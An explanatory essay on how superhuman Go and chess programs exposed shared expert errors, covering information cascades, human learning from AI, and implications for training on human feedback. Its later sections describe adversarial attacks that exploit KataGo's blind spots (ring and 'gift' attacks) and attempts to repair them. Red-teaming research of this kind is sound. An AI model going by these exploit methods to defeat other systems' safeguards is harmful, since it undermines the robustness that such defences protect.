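# What superhuman AI shows about expert error, and what it means for training on human feedback

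## How a stronger system can show that experts were wrong, and why they were

For decades, professional Go players considered an early invasion of the corner at the 3-3 point a mistake. Around the start of 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it against top professionals and won, and professionals soon began playing it too.

AlphaGo was a superhuman system, meaning a program that reliably outperforms the best humans at a defined task. Chess has had such programs for longer, and AI systems now also outdo specialists at predicting protein shapes and at some problems in mathematics. An expert consensus is a judgment that most recognised experts in a field held or acted on at a given time. It is normally the best opinion available, so there is nothing better to check it against. With a stronger system, researchers can check whether the experts were wrong and, if they were, ask whether they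 had followed each other, had never tried the alternative, or could not have seen it however hard they looked.

### What can mark an expert wrong

Any conclusion about whether the experts were wrong is only as reliable as the reference used to check their judgments, and some references are much more reliable than others.

The best evidence that experts were wrong is an exact solution or a checked proof. In chess, every position is a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw if both sides play perfectly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, count a move as an error only if it worsens that result for the player who makes it, for instance by turning a forced win into a draw. Nobody can compute the result for most positions, but programmers have done so for all positions with very few pieces by working backwards from finished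 games. The resulting lookup table, called a "tablebase", settles whether a move in one of those positions was an error. In mathematics, a proof that a computer has checked line by line is equally conclusive, provided the formal statement matches the question people had in mind.

Experiments are the next strongest evidence. A laboratory can measure a protein's structure and directly contradict a prediction, but measurements have errors, and laboratory conditions may differ from the ones the experts were talking about. Later outcomes are weaker evidence still. A player can win after a bad move, and a sound investment can lose money, so it takes many outcomes to show that a judgment was wrong.

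A stronger program's evaluation ranks last as evidence of expert error because it is still a judgment. Anderson and colleagues avoid using chess engines (ordinary chess-playing programs) to label errors for this reason. An engine may score one move above another when both lead to the same result, and then it is hard to call the lower-scored move a mistake. This objection is strongest when the difference in scores is small. If an engine that beats every human scores a move people favour as clearly losing, that is much better evidence, though the engine can still misjudge a particular position. The ranking is also rough here, because games between strong programs produce outcomes too. Ten thousand such games from the same position should outweigh a handful of human results.

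### Shared and individual error

If a good reference contradicts some experts, it matters whether their errors were individual or shared. Individual errors vary from expert to expert, with one guessing too high and another too low, so combining their judgments tends to cancel these errors out. A shared error is one that most experts make on the same question and in the same direction. Combining their judgments doesn't remove it, and adding more experts only makes it look better supported.

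The classic argument for trusting large groups, the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that their votes are independent. Under those assumptions, a big enough majority is almost never mistaken. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two assumptions are in tension. This may be true of experts because the textbooks, teachers and famous examples that make them competent are largely the same ones their colleagues learned from, so when the textbook is wrong, their colleagues are wrong too.

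### Three ways to share an error

Conformity means holding a judgment because others hold it, beyond what their evidence justifies. Even perfectly rational people can all end up ignoring what they know and following others, which economists call an information cascade. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed this independently.

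*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), explains the mechanism with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who choose in turn and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Suppose, for example, that a new chess opening is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each player's private analysis is right three times in four.

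- Ann's analysis comes out against the opening, so she rejects it. The odds are now 3 to 1 against.
- Bob's analysis comes out in favour. He can work out what Ann found, the two findings cancel, and he tosses a coin. It comes down on "reject".
- Carol's analysis also comes out in favour. She cannot tell whether Bob agreed with Ann or tossed a coin. Bob would reject a bad opening with probability 0.875 and a good one with probability 0.625, so his choice moves the odds from 3 to 4.2 against. Her own finding divides that by 3, which leaves 1.4 to 1 against. She rejects.

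Carol would have rejected the opening whatever her analysis had found, so the fourth player learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. Everyone from then on rejects the opening, although two of the first three analyses favoured it. Banerjee gives a more extreme example, in which 100 diners choose between two restaurants. The odds start at 51 to 49 for restaurant A, and 99 of the diners have private evidence for B. The one diner whose evidence favours A happens to choose first, and all 100 end up eating there.

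If $p$ is the accuracy of each person's evidence, the chance that the group settles on the right answer is $p(p+1)/(2(1-p+p^2))$. For $p = 0.75$ that is 81%, however long the queue. A player deciding alone would be right 75% of the time, and the whole group would be almost certain to be right if its members shared their analyses. Everyone in the queue is acting reasonably, but a thousand rejections contain only about two pieces of evidence, though they look like a thousand.

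For the same reason, cascades break easily. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that if about ten pieces of evidence per thousand people become public, each no better than one person's private analysis, the 81% rises to 98%. So a consensus that has survived decades of published results is unlikely to be a pure cascade. Other kinds of conformity are harder to break, because when a community punishes dissenters or people like to agree, the consensus gets stronger as it grows.

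Experts can leave an option untried, even when they aren't deferring to one another, because exploring it takes time, risk or unfamiliar knowledge. Denrell describes a related bias, the "hot stove effect", in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Learners who keep using options that seem good and avoid those that seem bad will discover when they have overrated an option, because they go on using it, but not when they have underrated one, because they have stopped. On its own this might produce only individual errors, with different people wrongly rejecting different options. The error becomes shared when an option is equally hard for everyone to explore. If a move works well only after fifty games of practice, it will look bad in the first five to every player who tries it.

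A cognitive limit is a bound on what people can calculate, perceive or remember, and it remains even when they think independently and try hard. The obvious example is calculation, as when a refutation lies twenty moves deep and no human looks that far. A less obvious example is attention. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reviews the psychologist Abraham Luchins's water-jug experiments, in which people practised one method on five puzzles and then met a puzzle that only a different, simpler method would solve. Of these people, 64% failed to solve it, compared with 5% of those who had not practised the first method.

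### Telling the explanations apart

Four tests help, and the explanations predict different results on them.

| Test | Conformity | Search cost | Cognitive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts judge in isolation | The error scatters | The error stays while exploring stays expensive | The error stays |
| More skill, more thinking time | Little change | Minutes help little, months of trials help a lot | The error falls, perhaps to a floor |
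| A one-line hint | Enough, if the expert trusts it | Often enough, if the cost lay in knowing where to look | Not enough if the difficulty is depth of calculation |
| Using the answer in new positions | Yes | Yes, with practice | No, or only in near-copies |

Isolating experts from one another is the most direct test for conformity, and whole groups can be isolated too. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment on music downloads in which separate online markets, each with its own visible record of earlier choices, ended up with popularity rankings that barely correlated. If independent communities of experts settle on different answers, early accidents and imitation are probably the cause, but if they all settle on the same wrong answer, the cause is something else.

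Isolation has a blind spot, though, as an experiment with chess players illustrates. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes how players looked for the shortest win in a position that contained two. One was a five-move checkmate that every good player knows, and the other was a less familiar win in three moves. No Candidate Master found the shorter win, and only 18% of Masters and 50% of International Masters, who are stronger still, did. The researchers then moved one bishop so that the familiar mate no longer worked, and every player who had missed the shorter win now found it. Eye-tracking of other Candidate Masters showed why players missed it. Although these Candidate Masters said they were looking for alternatives, their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the mate they already knew.

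The players made the same error even though none of them copied another. They had presumably all learned the familiar mate from much the same teaching, and testing experts separately doesn't remove the influence of their education.

In the same experiment, average club players also scored 0%, but on the second, easier version of the problem, so they could not find the win even with the familiar mate removed. The Candidate Masters could, and had missed it in the first version because the familiar mate got in the way. The two groups had the same failure rate for different reasons, and only the second version made it possible to tell those reasons apart.

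Anderson and colleagues used a tablebase to check 24.6 million decisions by amateur chess players, and another 880,000 from international tournaments, in positions with at most six pieces. Error rates fell steadily as players' ratings rose, as we would expect if a cognitive limit caused the errors. Yet in a few common positions, stronger amateurs erred more often than weaker ones. They were giving up forced wins, so a long-term plan can't explain their moves. A shortage of calculating power alone should not produce this pattern. The stronger players might have learned a rule of thumb that fails in those positions, but this is a guess.

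In three-minute games, having more than about ten seconds left on the clock made little further difference to players' error rate. Players who spent longer on a move were more likely to get it wrong, even in the same position. Long thought is often a sign that a player doesn't know what to do, so to learn whether more time reduces errors, a researcher has to assign the time rather than let players choose it.

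Moving the bishop in the chess experiment was close to a hint to forget the familiar mate. Players already knew to look for something better, because they had been asked to find the shortest win, but for many that was no help. A useful hint apparently has to point away from the old idea. But when the familiar move was an outright blunder, *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) found that all of the experts avoided it. We should therefore expect fixation on a familiar idea to protect habits that work tolerably well, and to be a poor explanation for disasters.

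The best evidence on the last test, whether experts can use an answer once they have seen it, comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by self-play, meaning games against itself scored only by who wins. They identified patterns in its network that were missing from human games, and chose positions to illustrate each one. Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in these positions, then studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then tried new positions built on the same patterns. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%.

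All four grandmasters improved, which is evidence against the idea that humans can't grasp the patterns. But each faced only 12 or 16 positions per stage, so the smallest gain was a single position, and there was no comparison group that skipped the lesson. Answers also counted as correct if they agreed with AlphaZero, which is the weakest kind of reference. In the last stage, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. They could see the idea but did not yet trust it, so their error looks more like habit than a failure of calculation.

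A single test rarely shows why experts were wrong, partly because the causes reinforce each other. In the model of *Information Sampling, Belief Synchronization, and Collective Illusions*, people are more likely to try a popular option, though they never infer from its popularity that it is better. A whole group can still go on believing that the best option is bad, because hardly anyone tries it again. This is partly conformity and partly search cost, so an isolation test and a hint would each detect only part of the cause. Success on new positions rules out a hard cognitive limit, but not conformity or search cost. The tests also need experts who have not yet seen the machine's answer, and hardly any are left for well-known Go or chess moves. For those moves, the evidence has to come from old game records, textbooks and what players said at the time.

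### Why the cause matters for human feedback

Human feedback means the ratings, comparisons or demonstrations by people that developers use to train an AI system. In a common set-up, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer $x$ a score $r(x)$, and the fitting adjusts the scores until $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$ is close to the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No step in this process checks whether the raters are right. Their individual errors largely average out in the fitting, but an error they share raises the scores of answers that contain it, and training then makes the main model more likely to repeat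 it. The remedy depends on why the raters share the error. Raters who echo each other can work separately, and raters who have never tried the better option may only need the time and money to try it. If raters cannot recognise the better answer, hiring more of them will not help, and the developers need an outcome reward, a training signal that comes from a checkable result such as a won game or a passed test.

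## Go: corner sequences that professionals had rejected

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them by filling the last empty point next to their group. Whoever surrounds more of the board wins. Black moves first, so White gets a few points of compensation, called komi.

Most games start in the corners, where the edges of the board already close off two sides. A player can stay near the edge to take territory, or play higher up to build influence, the effect that strong outside stones have on the area around them. The benefits of influence come later, and players can't count it the way they count territory, so they have relied on rules of thumb. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes one rule that the fourth line brings influence, the third line territory,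 and the second line "only defeat".

Players have also worked out hundreds of joseki, corner sequences that they regard as fair to both sides. Before strong programs existed, "fair" could only mean that good players were willing to take either side and that neither side did noticeably worse.

### The early 3-3 invasion

The star point, or 4-4 point, is on the fourth line from both edges. A stone there has influence toward the centre but leaves the corner open to invasion. *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior* (Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath, 2014) found that Black opened on a star point in 78% of professional games in 1977 and 82% in 1996, so professionals had many chances to invade the corner under one.

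Suppose White has a star stone at D4, in the lower left corner (letters count columns from the left, numbers count rows from the bottom). Black invades at C3, the 3-3 point. The textbook sequence then continues like this:

- Move 2: White blocks at D3, which stops Black from spreading along the lower side.
- Moves 3 to 8: Black pushes up the left side, close to the edge, while White builds a wall on the outside.
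- Moves 9 to 12: Black D2, White E2, Black C2, White F3.

Black ends up with a small, safe corner and White with a wall facing the rest of the board. Professionals considered this a bad trade for Black early in the game, when the board is almost empty and a wall is most useful. Lin (2017) explains in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that professionals saved the invasion for positions where approaching the star stone from outside was unattractive, for instance because White already had stones on both sides of it.

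AlphaGo invaded early but left out moves 9 to 12, which help White more than Black. They had looked like a small free gain for Black, because they tidy Black's corner and White has to answer both of Black's moves. But after White's answers, the stones at D3, E2 and F3 surround E3 on three sides, a shape players call a tiger's mouth. This closes the gap at the bottom of White's wall and makes it hard for Black to achieve anything on the lower side later.

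*The 3-3 Invasion 1*, a post on the strategy blog resigning in sente, explains why Black can skip the exchange. Black's stones in the unfinished corner survive with correct play even if White plays there first. Black was therefore strengthening White's wall to protect stones that were already safe. Skipping the exchange doesn't lose Black a turn either, because Black plays next whether the sequence stops at move 8 or move 12.

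The professionals were only partly wrong. Lin reports that players still regard White's position after all twelve moves as far better than Black's. The professionals' mistake was to treat those moves as a single unit. Lin calls this a "blind spot" and says that everyone who had learned the joseki would have played the last four moves automatically. This resembles the chess experiment in which a familiar checkmate kept strong players from finding a shorter one.

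In the winter of 2016–17 AlphaGo played 60 online games against professionals under the name Master. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, counted early 3-3 invasions in just two of them, according to AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017). In a later series of 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself, he counted about 40 of these invasions, including three in one game. The self-play games are much better evidence that the new version is better, because AlphaGo could probably have beaten its human opponents with the old moves too, whereas an equally strong opponent would have punished a bad invasion.

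Professionals took up the idea within months and soon added to it. At first they invaded, let the opponent build a wall, and then placed a stone to limit the wall's effect. Li Zhe, a Chinese professional, argued that the invasion also takes away the star stone's base and can make the wall itself a target. He tried this at move 7 of a game in April 2017. The world champion Ke Jie then invaded in almost every official game for a while, once as early as move 6. Defenders adapted too, and according to resigning in sente, White's old way of building the wall has largely disappeared from high-level openings.

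A hard cognitive limit is unlikely, because players who had never considered stopping at move 8 could use the idea in new positions, and improve on it, once they had seen it. But they had every reason to trust a hint from AlphaGo, so their quick success is consistent with conformity as well as with the difficulty of searching for such moves. Lin says that before AlphaGo people would have ridiculed anyone who invaded so early, which is at least a sign of social pressure.

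Comparing separate communities of players might have helped to distinguish the two explanations. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes how war and politics divided players in China, Japan and Korea for part of the twentieth century. But the three communities were never fully independent. The founder of Korea's professional association, for example, had studied in Japan. If all three rejected the same move, they may have learned to reject it from the same teachers.

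### Seventy years of professional moves

The 3-3 invasion is a single idea, and people remember it because it was striking. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how well professionals played in general. It covers more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game, and judges them against KataGo, an open-source superhuman program.

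For each position, KataGo picked its own move. It then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the move the professional had played, using 10,000 simulated game patterns per decision. The authors define a decision quality index as

$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (w_{\text{program}} - w_{\text{human}}),$$

where $w$ is the estimated chance of winning in per cent. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the professional's 49%, the professional scores 97.

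The quality of play barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. The researchers had expected more improvement before 2016. In those decades Go gained international tournaments, online play, digital archives of games and many more professionals. If most errors had been particular to individual players, these added chances to learn from one another should have removed some of them.

The line may be a bit too flat, though, because the estimates adjust for who is playing and so can miss improvement that comes from better players replacing weaker ones. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) cites an analysis of 300 years of games in which human moves increasingly matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise from 2017. Human players seem to have been improving slowly before then.

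Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. In each game they found the first move at which the sequence of moves so far matched no earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves had occurred before but the first ten had not, move 10 was the novel move. They subtracted its number from 60, so games that left known play earlier scored higher. The scores drifted down for decades, as expected when the stock of past games keeps growing. After 2016–17 they jumped, which means players were leaving known sequences earlier.

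The table shows the average quality of novel and familiar moves, in percentage points relative to familiar moves played before superhuman programs appeared.

| Period | Familiar moves | Novel moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved the most, going from clearly worse than familiar moves to very slightly worse. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* wrongly reports that they overtook familiar moves.

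### Why players kept to familiar moves

The figure of −0.61 helps distinguish between two explanations for why professionals kept to familiar moves: conformity and the effort of searching for good new ones. If they had kept to familiar moves only because everyone else did, with no good evidence behind them, players who broke away should have done about as well as the rest, but they did worse. Preferring familiar moves was a sensible policy, and the good new moves were hidden among a larger number of bad ones. We would expect this if the effort of searching was the main obstacle.

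One weakness of the argument is that a blunder nobody has made before also counts as a novel move, so some of the 0.61 points must come from ordinary mistakes rather than failed experiments. The average is also a poor guide to the best untried moves. Professionals could have been right to distrust novelty in general and still have ignored a few excellent ideas for fear of looking foolish.

Even so, 0.61 points is a small loss for one experiment. I suspect a player would have lost far more over the number of experiments needed.

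It takes about 2,500 games to show from results alone, with a margin of two standard errors, that a move wins 52% of games rather than 50%. Takemiya Masaki, the Japanese professional whose success made the star point popular, has 520 games as Black in the database that Beheim and colleagues used. No professional could have settled such a question by playing, so they had to rely on analysis, which depended on the same judgments about influence that were in doubt.

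Shin and colleagues note that the quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen again. They suggest that players may have found better openings and dropped them because they didn't recognize how good those openings were. This would be an example of Denrell's hot stove effect across a whole profession, but the pattern is faint and they offer the explanation only as a possibility.

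Professionals copy each other. Beheim and colleagues analysed 31,137 games and found that a player's own recent habits and the move's recent popularity among all professionals were about equally important in predicting whether Black would open on a star point. An average player chose the star point 53.2% of the time. The probability rose to 58.7% for someone who had used it in 60% of their own games over the previous two years, and to 59.0% when it had appeared in 60% of all professionals' games. Individual players varied widely. Popularity predicted the choices of Lee Sedol, the champion who later lost to AlphaGo, much better than his own past play did, while Takemiya almost completely ignored it.

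Players may copy a popular move because its popularity is evidence that it is good, rather than to conform. Popularity had more effect when the move had also been winning. If the star point's win rate was ten percentage points above its main rival's, the 59.0% rose to 61.4%. Players who switched together after reading the same new analysis would also look like copiers in these data. No reference has shown that either of the two usual first moves is a mistake.

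Beheim's later paper describes a more likely case of conformity. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move in one opening. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate, yet it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. Players apparently gave one man's opinion more weight than the results. He may have been right, but if he was wrong, players were unlikely to find out because hardly anyone still played the move.

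### What players learned from programs

An obvious objection to the findings of Shin and colleagues is that professionals may have got better only by memorising KataGo-like openings. The authors tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games have left every known sequence, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
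- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line, where a memorised sequence would be no use. These replies improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before the arrival of superhuman programs, so that copied moves would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These checks make it very unlikely that players were only repeating whole memorised sequences, but they are weaker evidence against memorisation of shorter sequences or single moves. A player can use a memorised corner joseki even when the whole-board position is new, and a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be one that another program recommended.

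What a program lets players see also seems to matter. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. On average, a move lowered the player's winning chances by 3.52 percentage points compared with the choice of Leela Zero, another open-source program. This gap shrank only slightly after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, when players could study AlphaGo's moves but, much like people in a cascade, had to guess at the reasons. It shrank markedly after the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, when players could put any position to a program and see the moves it considered, its estimate of the winning chances, and its predicted continuation.

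Some South Korean players had no access to Go programs during their compulsory military service, which made them a comparison group. After Leela Zero came out, players with access improved and those without it did not. Military service may also reduce other kinds of practice, so the programs may not explain the whole difference, but the result makes it unlikely that Korean players were improving anyway.

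The gains came almost entirely in each player's first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, the gap stayed about the same as before AlphaGo. Openings recur and players can prepare them, whereas middle-game positions differ between games and demand more calculation. The early errors therefore seem correctable with better information, while the later ones seem to come more from a cognitive limit.

In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found a similar improvement in 750,990 moves played from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when an earlier program called Leela became public, professionals' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's. The gap then fell by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Young players improved most, perhaps because they had less to unlearn or were more willing to use the software.

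Not all of this gain came from overturning a consensus. Choi and colleagues attribute much of it to players making fewer large errors, defined as moves that lose at least ten points, and to the worst mistake in a game shrinking by four to seven points. Many of these errors were probably individual ones that other professionals would have recognised at once. The improvement since 2016 is therefore an upper estimate of how much shared error the programs have corrected so far.

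### More uniform corners, familiar first moves

Professionals now play much more alike in the corners. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared the first eight alternating moves in a corner across 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns accounted for 8 to 13% of the total before AI programs became available and for up to 37% afterwards. The pattern that became most common had almost never appeared before, and its share reached 18.7%.

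The sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. The strongest players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the corners that the top tenth of players began, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth.

This convergence is consistent with the rise in novelty because the two studies count different things. Shin and colleagues compare sequences on the whole board, and players can combine a few standard corners in many new ways. According to the program, the new patterns are better balanced than the ones they replaced, so we would expect some convergence as players find better answers. But professionals now take those answers from a handful of similar programs, so an error in the programs could become an error shared by the players.

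The main families of opening moves that players had developed during the twentieth century, by contrast, survived the arrival of superhuman programs. Beheim (2025) examined the first pair of moves in 118,348 games since 1600. Variety reached its low point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and increased moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, then settled.

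Beheim takes this as a sign that humans and programs had arrived at similar openings, even though later programs learned without human games. His data contain only games between humans, so the evidence is indirect. Still, professionals mostly kept their old first moves despite a strong incentive to drop weak ones, so this part of the expert consensus appears to have been sound.

Games have not become simpler either. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to measure how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The measure is high when a single move can change the fate of several groups. It peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its old level, so modern professionals leave more of the board unsettled at once. But the increase began around 2008, when Go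 programs were improving but still far weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't have started it.

### A missed move on a 7-by-7 board

Go enthusiasts have also tried to solve the game on much smaller boards. On a 7-by-7 board, they have tried to work out how many points Black wins by if both sides play perfectly, which is the komi that would make the game fair. For decades, most analyses put this number at 9 under Japanese rules. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* explains why it is probably 8.

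The earlier analysts had missed White's cut at move 12, which seems simply to lose a stone. If Black captures the stone, White gains a forcing move nearby that would otherwise fail. If Black resists, a very complicated fight follows, and Black apparently comes out of it no better. The cut also makes a quiet connecting move earlier in the game viable. Most analysts had rejected that move because they did not know about the cut.

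Shallow calculation is a more likely explanation than fear of ridicule, because the cut works only if White survives the fights that follow. The analysts had little reason to fear ridicule, since they were looking for the best moves with no tournament at stake, and considering strange moves was part of their job. Later analysts may also have trusted earlier ones about which openings they could skip.

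Another, simpler obstacle was that nobody had put together the evidence for 8, though it had been in print for years. In 2011 Chou and colleagues published an analysis, made with an earlier program, that contained the crucial moves. They did not record who would play last, which distinguishes 8 from 9 under Japanese rules, and they drew no overall conclusion. Li Zhe led another attempt to solve the board in 2015, possibly without knowing of their paper.

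The new answer is unproven. KataGo misjudged some of these positions until it searched more deeply. The page presenting the result says that KataGo may still be missing something and invites readers to look for a refutation.

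## Positions that the strongest game programs misjudged

Much of the evidence that Go professionals were wrong comes from KataGo's estimates, so KataGo's own errors matter. On average it is far stronger than any human. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo with a two-stone head start. He still lost the first game, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), but won the other two, according to the Korean reporter 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). But a program can win nearly all its games and still badly misjudge positions that rarely come up in them.

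KataGo learns by self-play. Given a position, its neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. A search uses the network to explore continuations, and training adjusts the network to match the search's choice of moves and the game's result. Volunteers' computers have generated more than 92 million games for KataGo since November 2020, but nearly all contain only positions that KataGo's own play leads to. If the network wrongly rates a shape as safe, neither side attacks it, so no lost game corrects the estimate, much as in the hot stove effect.

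### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program to look for positions that KataGo misjudged. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to help predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

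The first attacker exploited a technicality in the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers stopped KataGo from doing this and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. Its games typically go like this:

- The attacker builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring.
- The attacker surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties, the empty points next to it.
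- KataGo plays elsewhere when it should be rescuing the ring, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

The new attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it won all 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour per move even on a fast home computer.

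For most of these games KataGo put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The estimates overstated KataGo's chance of winning with its own play, though some were right about the position itself, because KataGo could often have saved the ring until quite late.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people can now beat the best programs by playing chaotically, even at a nine-stone handicap, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke was probably describing the same weakness.

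David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. It might count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding the liberties next to each. This works if the group is a line or a branching tree. In a ring, the total can go round and include the same liberties two or three times, so a doomed group looks safe. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept the fight otherwise similar, the misjudgment disappeared.

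A correct method would use more of the network's capacity, and Wu estimates that large rings are in danger in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so training did little to favor such a method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this combination of network design and scarce data was the main cause.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon won almost no games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the repaired KataGo. They also tried two other defenses: nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and a new program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly.

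| Program under attack | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
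| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It then has to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this, so the attacker keeps a group that should have died.

The repairs helped. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender used 4,096 search steps. Defending against an attack that never changes also required few resources. But the defenders didn't learn the general idea behind the attack, and they lost to variations that a human would find no harder than the original.

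The newer attacks are harder for people to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with one of the ring attacks, according to *Positional adversarial training*, a page by the same team. With the larger ring, Pelrine won at 4,096 search steps after only two failures. The gift attack worked for Pelrine only when KataGo used almost no search.

The vision transformer's losses show that passing information between neighbours can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that shares its mistakes. This fits Wu's point about scarce data.

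### The flying dagger

The ring attack hardly affects the finding that professional play barely improved before 2016. The study behind that finding used only the first 60 moves of each game, and professionals very rarely build such rings. It would matter more if the program misjudged an opening sequence.

The "flying dagger", named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, is a joseki that can follow a 3-3 invasion. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, Wu (writing as lightvector, 2021) suggests that it may be more complex than the most notorious older joseki. Even programs have blind spots in some of its lines unless they have had special training.

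KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes that training. KataGo still played both sides of every game, but 5 to 10% of the games used positions from human play and other outside sources. Some of these positions came with a hint, which was a surprising move that might be good, and the search had to examine it more deeply. The developers hoped that the new networks would understand the flying dagger significantly better, though still imperfectly. The new networks were no stronger, and perhaps slightly weaker, in games against earlier versions of KataGo, so anyone who measured progress only by such games might have concluded that the training had achieved nothing. According to KataGo's training history, the first experiments with outside data took place in the last 40 days of a run that ended in June 2020.

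The vision transformer program had no such training, and it had the same blind spot. According to the team's page *Vision transformer*, Ryan Li, a professional, started a flying dagger joseki at move 8 and gained a considerable advantage from the program's mistakes. Li won that game but lost the rematch, after agreeing to avoid the joseki. Two games are too few to judge overall strength, but the opening mistakes in the first are what we would expect if self-play alone tends to miss these lines.

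### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

The ring attack exposes errors because KataGo loses the game. To find an error in a single evaluation, researchers need a test that doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses pairs of questions whose true answers must be related. For example, the men's 100-metre world record can't get slower, so a forecaster's figure for 2040 must not be slower than the same forecaster's figure for 2032. If it is, we know before either year arrives that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

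In chess, a position and its mirror image can have the same true value $v$ even though nobody knows what $v$ is. If a program gives the two positions the values $f_1$ and $f_2$, then

$$|f_1 - v| + |f_2 - v| \geq |f_1 - f_2|,$$

so at least one evaluation is off by half the gap or more.

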